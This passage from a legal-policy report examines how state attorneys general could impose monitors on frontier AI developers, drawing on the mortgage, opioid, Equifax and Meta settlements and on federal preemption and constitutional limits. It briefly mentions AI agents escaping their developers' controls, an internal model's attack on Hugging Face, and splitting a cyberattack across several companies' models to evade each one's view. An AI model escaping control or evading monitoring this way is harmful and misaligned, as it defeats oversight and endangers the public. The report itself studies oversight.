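The mortgage case followed revelations that bank employees had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. Unusually, the parties filed the consent judgments in a single federal court in Washington, D.C. The monitor was Joseph Smith, a former banking commissioner of North Carolina.

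The settlement contained about 300 servicing standards, and the metrics turned the most important ones into yes-or-no questions about individual loans. One question was whether the bank had wrongly foreclosed, and the bank failed that metric if its error rate exceeded 1 percent. The limit for wrongly denying a loan modification was 5 percent.

Each bank had an internal review group, separate from its mortgage business, that tested a random sample of loans every quarter. The sampling formula used an assumed error rate of 5 percent and a target margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence (one-tailed), which gives a sample of about 320 loans. Smith's accountants then rechecked some of the group's work.

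A bank that failed a metric had to write a correction plan, carry it out and pass a new test. It generally risked a penalty only if it failed again. The maximum penalty was $1 million, or $5 million for repeated and widespread failure on a few of the most serious metrics.

Smith reported in June 2013 that four of the five banks had failed at least one metric. That October he added four metrics after borrowers and their advocates complained about problems that the original 29 didn't measure well, such as banks' handling of loan modification requests.

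The most useful lesson for AI comes from Ocwen, where precise metrics did not help while the company controlled the people measuring them. Ocwen, the mortgage company that later had a monitor chosen by New York's financial regulator, had taken on duties under the national settlement when it bought loan-servicing rights the settlement covered. In 2014 an employee told Smith's team about problems in Ocwen's internal review group. Smith investigated and concluded that the group lacked independence and that he couldn't rely on some of its test results.

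#### Opioid distributors: a shared view

The states accused the three distributors of shipping huge quantities of opioids to pharmacies despite signs that people were diverting the drugs to illegal use. Each distributor could see only its own shipments. If each had set a limit of 10,000 pills a month for a pharmacy, and the pharmacy bought 9,000 from each, all three orders would have looked acceptable even though the pharmacy was receiving 27,000 pills a month.

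The settlement created an independent clearinghouse to combine the three companies' data, so that each distributor could consider a pharmacy's total purchases. The companies also had to block and report suspicious orders and keep sales staff from influencing decisions about them. A monitor reviews samples of those decisions. Much less is public about this monitor's findings than about Smith's work, so it is hard to judge how well the design has worked.

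AI developers similarly see only the requests sent to their own models. Someone planning a cyberattack could divide the work among several companies' models so that each company saw only harmless-looking requests. A clearinghouse could reveal the pattern, but it would have to handle private conversations, which are much more sensitive than pill counts.

#### Equifax: periodic assessments

In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company. According to the FTC, Equifax's security team had ordered staff to fix the vulnerable software within 48 hours but didn't check that they had. Similarly, the hypothetical AI developer promised outside tests that never took place.

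Under the federal order, Equifax must hire an outside assessor every two years, with the FTC's approval. The assessor must do its own sampling, interview employees, review documents and identify the evidence for its conclusions, rather than rely solely on management's word. It judges whether the security program as a whole meets the order's requirements, and the order doesn't set an error rate.

Equifax's assessments aren't routinely published, so outsiders know little about their findings. The privacy assessments that Facebook agreed to under a 2012 FTC order give reason for caution. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017, even though Facebook learned in December 2015 that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. The FTC's requirements for Equifax's assessor address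 some of the weaknesses in the earlier model.

### What attorneys general have demanded from AI companies

In December 2025 a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The attorneys general demanded audits by independent reviewers who could test models before release without retaliation and publish their findings without the company's approval. They asked the companies to commit to these and other safeguards by January 16, 2026.

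The letter had no legal force and addressed psychological harm, not catastrophic risk, but it asked for more freedom to publish than OpenAI later gave its embedded assessors. If a multistate investigation of an AI developer led to negotiations, the letter would be a natural starting point for the states.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already obtained safety commitments from OpenAI without suing. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring after it accepted several conditions, including that the safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to stop a model's release. The states had influence because OpenAI needed them not to block the deal.

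Other states have gone to court alone. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. Florida seeks an injunction and abatement, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. California's November suit over escaped AI agents relies on similar kinds of law but involves very different facts.

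In November another group of 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction of the chatbot company Character.AI. The sale included the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A settlement with an AI developer should therefore bind any company that buys its models, as the mortgage settlement bound Ocwen.

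#### The Meta settlement

The largest recent multistate case against a technology company ended in August 2026. The states, led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, accused Meta of hiding findings that Facebook and Instagram were addictive (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, 2026). Meta settled a few days into the trial. It will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).

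California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the reforms mattered more than the money. As he described them, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop showing them "likes" on their posts. An outsider could check any of these changes with a few teenage test accounts, but would find it much harder to check a promise to keep teenagers safe.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt," according to Eastman (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*. New Mexico had already sued Meta on its own, and its courts have ordered the company to pay $942 million in total, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. If the 52 attorneys general whom Meta (2026) counted in the settlement divided $17.1 billion equally, each would get about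 $329 million. New Mexico's sum is nearly three times that, but Meta has said it will appeal, while the states that settled don't have to defend a verdict.

#### New Mexico's request for a monitor

New Mexico's case against Meta is the closest recent example of a state asking a court to impose a monitor on a technology company that refused one. The first phase was a jury trial under the state's consumer protection law. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, the jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty at the $5,000 maximum for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a bench trial in May to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and, if so, what remedy to order.

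New Mexico asked for an independent monitor (KANW, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). It also wanted Meta to verify with 99 percent accuracy that users were at least 13 (AI Law Wiki, *New Mexico v Meta Shutdown Threat*, 2026). Meta called the state's demands technically impractical, and one of its compliance executives testified that a monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features (Salvatore, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*, 2026). An AI developer could make the same argument, which would have some force if the monitor had to approve each change but much less if the monitor only checked records.

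Biedscheid said during the trial that the request for a monitor had positive aspects but probably needed narrowing, according to *Judge considers ordering Meta to revamp its apps*. In his August 6 decision, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund and, as KANW reported, to submit written compliance reports every six months for five years. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) describes court supervision but doesn't mention an outside monitor. The state seems to have got less than it asked for, since a company's own reports are a much weaker check than an outside monitor.

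Two parts of the decision matter for AI cases. Biedscheid found California's lead paint case, *ConAgra*, persuasive on causation, so at least one court has applied *ConAgra*'s reasoning to software. He also treated the jury's finding of 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable. A state that had proved violations of an AI safety law could try to use those violations the same way in a nuisance case.

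But the judgment (New Mexico Courts, 2026) allows an order against future harm only if the harm is "highly probable," not if it is "merely uncertain or contingent." A state whose only evidence was a skipped test for catastrophic risk would struggle to meet that standard. The chance that any one model will help kill 50 people may be alarmingly high and still be well short of probable.

Biedscheid also declined to restrict features such as infinite scroll, because restricting Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that use them. When Meta settled, it made a similar point by calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. AI developers compete at least as fiercely, so the states would find it easier to get demanding terms by negotiating with several developers at once, as they did with the mortgage servicers and opioid distributors.

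### Sharing confidential safety reports between states

Before states can investigate together, one of them has to learn that something went wrong. Only California, New York and Illinois require developers to send them incident reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the RAISE Act exempts New York's reports from the state's public records law, so the other 47 states can't get them through a records request.

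Narayan proposed that New York share these reports through a platform that state financial regulators already use. The argument is that confidential reports may be the only way for a state to learn early about risks from models the public never sees. AI companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than in their public products, as in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

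The proposal wouldn't require new legislation, because the RAISE Act already lets DIGIT forward reports to other government bodies. DIGIT would decide who needed each report and send it through the existing secure channel. DFS, which houses DIGIT, has long experience with this kind of exchange. State banking regulators already coordinate examinations and licensing through systems run by their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors.

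A banking regulator in another state usually has no responsibility for AI, so DIGIT would need to reach attorneys general and emergency officials, who may not have access to the platform. The states would also have to agree on how recipients could use the reports. If any attorney general could use the reports as the basis for a lawsuit, developers would have reason to write them as vaguely as the law allows. Prohibiting that use would still let the states learn more about the risks, but sharing would then do little for enforcement.

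Sharing reports also poses a security risk, because detailed accounts of how models escaped their developers' controls would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. DIGIT could reduce that risk by sharing a short notice giving the date, company and type of incident, and releasing the full report only to states that explained why they needed it.

California would find it harder to share information with New York than the reverse, because SB 53 restricts who can see developers' summaries of internal risks. New York might therefore share more than it received.

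The platform wouldn't have revealed that the hypothetical developer skipped its promised tests, because a missed test isn't a reportable incident. The states would have to learn that some other way, such as from an employee.

### Which design fits a frontier developer

Suppose an employee does come forward, and 40 attorneys general investigate the hypothetical developer for making two untested releases and falsely claiming compliance.

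Most of those states have no frontier AI law, so they couldn't sue over the missed tests. They would focus on the false claim instead, and the penalties could be much larger than under the RAISE Act. If a state had a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, like New Mexico's, and a court counted one violation for each of 2,000 business customers who received the claim, the maximum would be $10 million in that state alone, compared with $7 million under the RAISE Act. The developer would have good reason to settle with all the states together, and might accept a two-year monitor as part of the settlement.

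The mortgage settlement's design is the best starting point because it separated facts that an outsider can check from judgments about whether a bank had behaved well. Its error-rate limits wouldn't transfer directly. A 5 percent limit makes sense for thousands of loans, but a developer with two releases a year can only have an error rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the only sensible limit for promises about releases is zero.

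Many promises in safety frameworks, such as one to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, can't be judged as simply kept or broken, so no monitor could calculate an error rate for them. The Equifax settlement's design works better for vague duties because the assessor reviews the whole program, but an assessment every two years is too slow for this industry. A developer that released a model every six months could release four before the assessor reported. The parties could instead write a number into the settlement where the framework has none, as in these draft metrics.

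| Metric | Evidence the monitor would check | Passing result | Hypothetical developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test completed before release | The tester's signed report, and logs showing that the tested model was the one released | Every release | 0 of 2 |
| Time allowed for the test | Access logs from the company's servers and the tester's own records | At least 15 working days per release | 0 days for both |
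| Public claims about outside testing | Records that existed when the company made each claim | No materially false claim | 1 false claim |

Error rates could still work for activities that happen thousands of times a week. If the developer also agreed to record everything its internal AI agents did, the monitor could check a random sample of 300 agent runs each quarter for complete logs. If 1 percent of all runs were missing logs, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

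It would be better to require the company to send the monitor proof of the test five working days before release than to let it correct a failure before facing a penalty, as the mortgage servicers could. A developer can't undo an attack that its untested model made possible, whereas a bank can often compensate a borrower it has wronged. The parties could also agree on a fixed payment for a missed test, perhaps $10 million, so that missing one would cost the company more than the state laws' penalties.

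A developer could still satisfy the first two metrics by hiring an inexperienced tester and giving it 15 days with too little computing power. The settlement could reduce that risk by letting the states approve the tester and requiring the tester to report any restrictions on its work directly to the monitor. Ocwen's experience suggests that the monitor should also collect logs directly from the company's systems instead of relying on an internal team to select them.

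## Federal and constitutional limits on state enforcement

Congress could displace all three frontier AI laws with one statute, and the sponsors of a bill now in the House want to do that. The president can't do it alone. Objections based on free speech and interstate commerce are less of a threat to the laws, though courts could strike down some of the publication requirements on free speech grounds. A monitorship is less vulnerable to federal preemption than the statutes are, because a court could appoint a monitor under general laws on fraud and business conduct, which the House proposals would mostly leave in place.

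### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by rule, but only if Congress gave it power over the subject.

An executive order instructs federal officials and does not by itself override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not bind Texas. The memorandum had directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners.

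President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies these tasks:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for some broadband money.
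- Agencies must consider giving certain grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

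The FCC standard comes closest to the frontier AI laws, but Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, not AI models. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket preemption of state net neutrality rules because the agency lacked authority for it. The Federal Trade Commission's task has little to do with the frontier laws because none of them requires developers to change a model's answers.

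The grant conditions may be a bigger practical threat. A state that signed an agreement not to enforce its AI law would keep the statute, but its attorney general couldn't enforce it during the funding period. The state could challenge the condition by arguing that Congress, not the president, sets the terms of federal spending, but that wouldn't help much if the state had already decided it needed the money.

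### The Justice Department's task force

The Attorney General announced the task force in a Justice Department memo of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that creating the task force doesn't displace any state law or change what AI companies have to do. The department still has to persuade a judge that a particular law is invalid.

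On April 24 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the federal complaint didn't mention effects on interstate commerce, one of the grounds listed in Trump's order. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list of onerous laws, which was due on March 11. That also delayed the FCC, whose 90-day deadline starts only when the list is published.

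Colorado has since replaced its AI law. The Trump administration's July proposal against ideological requirements in state AI laws specifically mentioned the Colorado law, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point without joining the case. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department objected that the law could cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned about excessive state measures that harm national security.

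Neither case is much of a guide to how a challenge to a safety framework or audit requirement would fare. The frontier laws contain nothing about diversity or nude images, so the department would need different arguments to challenge them. No court appears to have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

A separate Justice Department group, formed in November 2026, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

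### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that any successful preemption bill will need bipartisan support.

| Proposal in 2026 | Status | Effect on frontier AI laws | Effect on general consumer and nuisance law |
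|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Discussion draft | Preempts them for three years | Exempts it |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | In House committees | Preempts them with no end date | Exempts it if it doesn't "target" AI developers |
| Senate draft (September) | Under negotiation when reported | Overrides state AI laws | Unclear |

#### The Great American AI Act

The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could preempt the three frontier laws but not laws of general applicability.

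Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just how it is worded. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that under this approach, the federal draft would also preempt California's law on disclosing training data and parts of a Texas AI law. He thinks the draft has the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption would make it harmful overall. In his view, the larger loss would be the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

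#### The FRONTIER Act

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the bill's targets.

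A court would probably apply the ban to the three existing laws despite the word "new", because the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the obligations it covers. If "new" meant only obligations created after the bill passed, those laws would survive, which is plainly not what the sponsors want. The phrase "adopt or enforce" might even prevent a state from collecting a penalty for an earlier violation, though the state could argue that Congress must be clearer before it cancels liability for past conduct.

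A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) that depends on SB 53 would lose its basis, at least for later violations. But the attorney general could still sue over a false claim that outsiders had tested a model, because the ban on deceiving customers applies to every business. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI should also mostly survive, because an order to run hacking tests on isolated machines isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

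A court-appointed monitor is harder to classify. The bill's ban includes any "order," and its audit category includes outside checks on how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer would argue that appointing a monitor to check its safety tests imposes this kind of obligation, and that an order against one AI company targets an AI developer.

The state would reply that the exemption protects general laws and the orders that enforce them. I think this is the better reading, because otherwise an AI company could escape part of a fraud judgment that any other company would have to obey. A judge could still reduce the risk by limiting the monitor to checking whether the company's public claims were true.

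#### What the states would get in exchange

The FRONTIER Act would require more outside review than any state does now. It would require large frontier developers, defined partly as those spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years, to undergo an annual compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. That organization could question staff. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, whereas under Illinois's audit duty the company sees the report first.

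State attorneys general could choose to receive the adequacy reports and sue under the federal law, including for an injunction over violations of the rules on these assessments. They would have to notify the US attorney general, and their lawsuits would be paused if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

The penalties could also be much higher, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If the hypothetical developer spent enough on AI to be covered, and a court treated each of its two missed tests as a violation lasting 30 days, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $4 million for the same two tests under the RAISE Act. The developer would argue that each violation ended when it released the model.

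#### Prospects

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*) and doesn't appear to have passed either chamber. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and Democrats will control the next Congress. Their control probably makes Congress less likely to preempt state laws without setting federal safety rules, but the FRONTIER Act has Democratic sponsors who could reintroduce it.

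### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish a safety framework forces it to take a public position on the disputed question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Trump's order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, so this argument is probably also the federal government's most direct way to challenge the frontier laws.

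#### Which test applies

Much depends on how closely a court examines the law.

- **Factual disclosures about a product or service:** A state can generally require these if they are uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose in their advertisements that clients might owe costs if they lost.
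- **Other rules on commercial speech:** The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary.
- **Compelled speech that isn't commercial:** The court usually applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. States often lose under this test.

#### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The most important precedent for SB 53 is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California, which published the reports, called the law a transparency measure.

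The appeals court held that the reports probably weren't commercial speech, because they went beyond describing a product and made companies express views on controversial categories of speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed that test. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

A developer would argue that its framework, like those reports, is not an advertisement. It could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the same court blocked a duty to report on the risk that children would see harmful content online. SB 53 also covers a risk created by words, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert help with weapons.

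The state has a fairly strong answer. A framework describes how a company tests and secures its own product, and the company decides what to promise. SB 53 doesn't make a developer define hate speech or declare its models dangerous. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit struck down a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger, but that law required sellers to repeat the state's conclusion. Under SB 53, a developer that considers catastrophic risk negligible can write that in its framework and explain why.

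A March 2026 ruling also helps the state. xAI had challenged California's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, and a federal judge refused to block the requirement while the case continued. Facts about training data are less controversial than an assessment of catastrophic risk, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for SB 53.

#### What would survive a successful challenge

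If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored, because a judge might ask why a company has to publish its risk assessments when it could send them to the state confidentially.

A developer that won on this point might therefore escape only the duty to publish. The state could still require confidential reports. It could also still punish false statements, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But SB 53's penalty for failing to follow a framework would be much less useful if companies no longer had to publish one.

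The Illinois audit has a similar weak point because the company must publish the auditor's findings itself. Letting the auditor read its records doesn't require the company to say anything. In a 2015 case about minerals from war zones in central Africa, a federal appeals court held that regulators couldn't make companies announce that their products had "not been found to be" conflict free. An Illinois developer could raise the same objection to publishing an auditor's criticism. The legislature could avoid most of this problem by having the state publish the report.

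The compelled-speech objection is weakest against a monitor, who reads documents and reports to a judge, because the company doesn't have to publish anything. The company might challenge an order to post a correction, but courts have long required corrections from companies that misled their customers.

### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A developer could argue on this basis that Illinois may not audit how a California company trains its models.

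In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge a state law for controlling conduct in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all of the pork came from farms in other states, so farmers there had to change their barns or lose California's customers. The court rejected the idea that this kind of effect makes a state law almost automatically invalid. It emphasized that the main concern is discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and California held its own farmers to the same rule.

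The frontier AI laws also apply equally to in-state and out-of-state companies, except that the RAISE Act's exemption for academic research covers only New York colleges. A developer could call that discrimination, but it would have to explain how a college's research competes with its business. Even if the developer won, a court could remove the preference and keep the rest of the act.

*Ross* left open a second argument, based on an older test that lets a court strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, believed judges couldn't weigh that burden against the moral benefits claimed for the law.

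A developer could show some burden from three sets of filings and an annual audit, but the duties rarely conflict. A company that reports an incident by the New York and Illinois deadlines also meets California's longer one. The cost of compliance is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is considerable.

This objection would be stronger if one state ordered a developer to release a model and another ordered it not to. A monitor who checks facts in California for a New York judge creates no such conflict, because a court with authority over a company can supervise what it does in other states. The developer might persuade the judge to limit the monitor's work to models available in New York, but probably not to cancel it.

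### Clauses that defer to federal law

The state laws also sometimes give way to federal requirements. Where one of SB 53's duties "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract, the developer is excused from that duty as far as the conflict goes. If a defense contract forbade a developer to reveal the results of a classified test, the developer could leave those results out of its published report, but it would still have to test its commercial models as promised.

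The federal government could try to widen this exception by writing contracts that forbid developers from sharing any safety information with states. Such a contract would give a developer a better excuse for withholding information from states, but not for making false claims to its customers. A court might also doubt that a contract to supply one model excused the developer from reporting on its other models.

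Like New York, California can accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Its Office of Emergency Services has to designate the standard by regulation, and the developer has to declare that it will follow that standard. A developer that then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reports, so a developer can't use it to avoid its safety framework.

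Illinois's clause covers more than incident reports. It requires that the federal standard include audits. The FRONTIER Act would meet that condition, but it would also preempt the Illinois law directly. None of these clauses gives a developer much protection against a monitor appointed because of fraud.

### Whether consent would avoid these limits

A developer can usually waive its First Amendment and Commerce Clause objections in a settlement if it does so knowingly and voluntarily, and the state would want that waiver in writing. For example, the developer could agree to publish a monitor's findings even if a law requiring publication would be unconstitutional.

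A developer's consent to a monitorship gives less protection against preemption, because Congress could pass a law such as the FRONTIER Act after the parties settle. Courts can modify a consent judgment when the law changes, so the developer could then ask a judge to end the monitorship on the ground that the Act prohibits state-ordered verification.

The state's best answer comes from *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Customers sued the airline for changing the rules of its frequent flyer program. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute, but it let them sue for breach of contract because the airline itself had made the promises they sought to enforce. A developer that signed a settlement has also made its own promise. The comparison is imperfect because the state would be a party to the agreement and would have obtained it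 by threatening to sue.

The parties could reduce the uncertainty by basing the monitor on the false claim of compliance instead of the frontier AI law, and by adding a contract term to the settlement that keeps the monitor in place if Congress preempts that law. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* describes eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under their unfair and deceptive practices laws. A settlement of claims like those wouldn't depend on a frontier AI statute.
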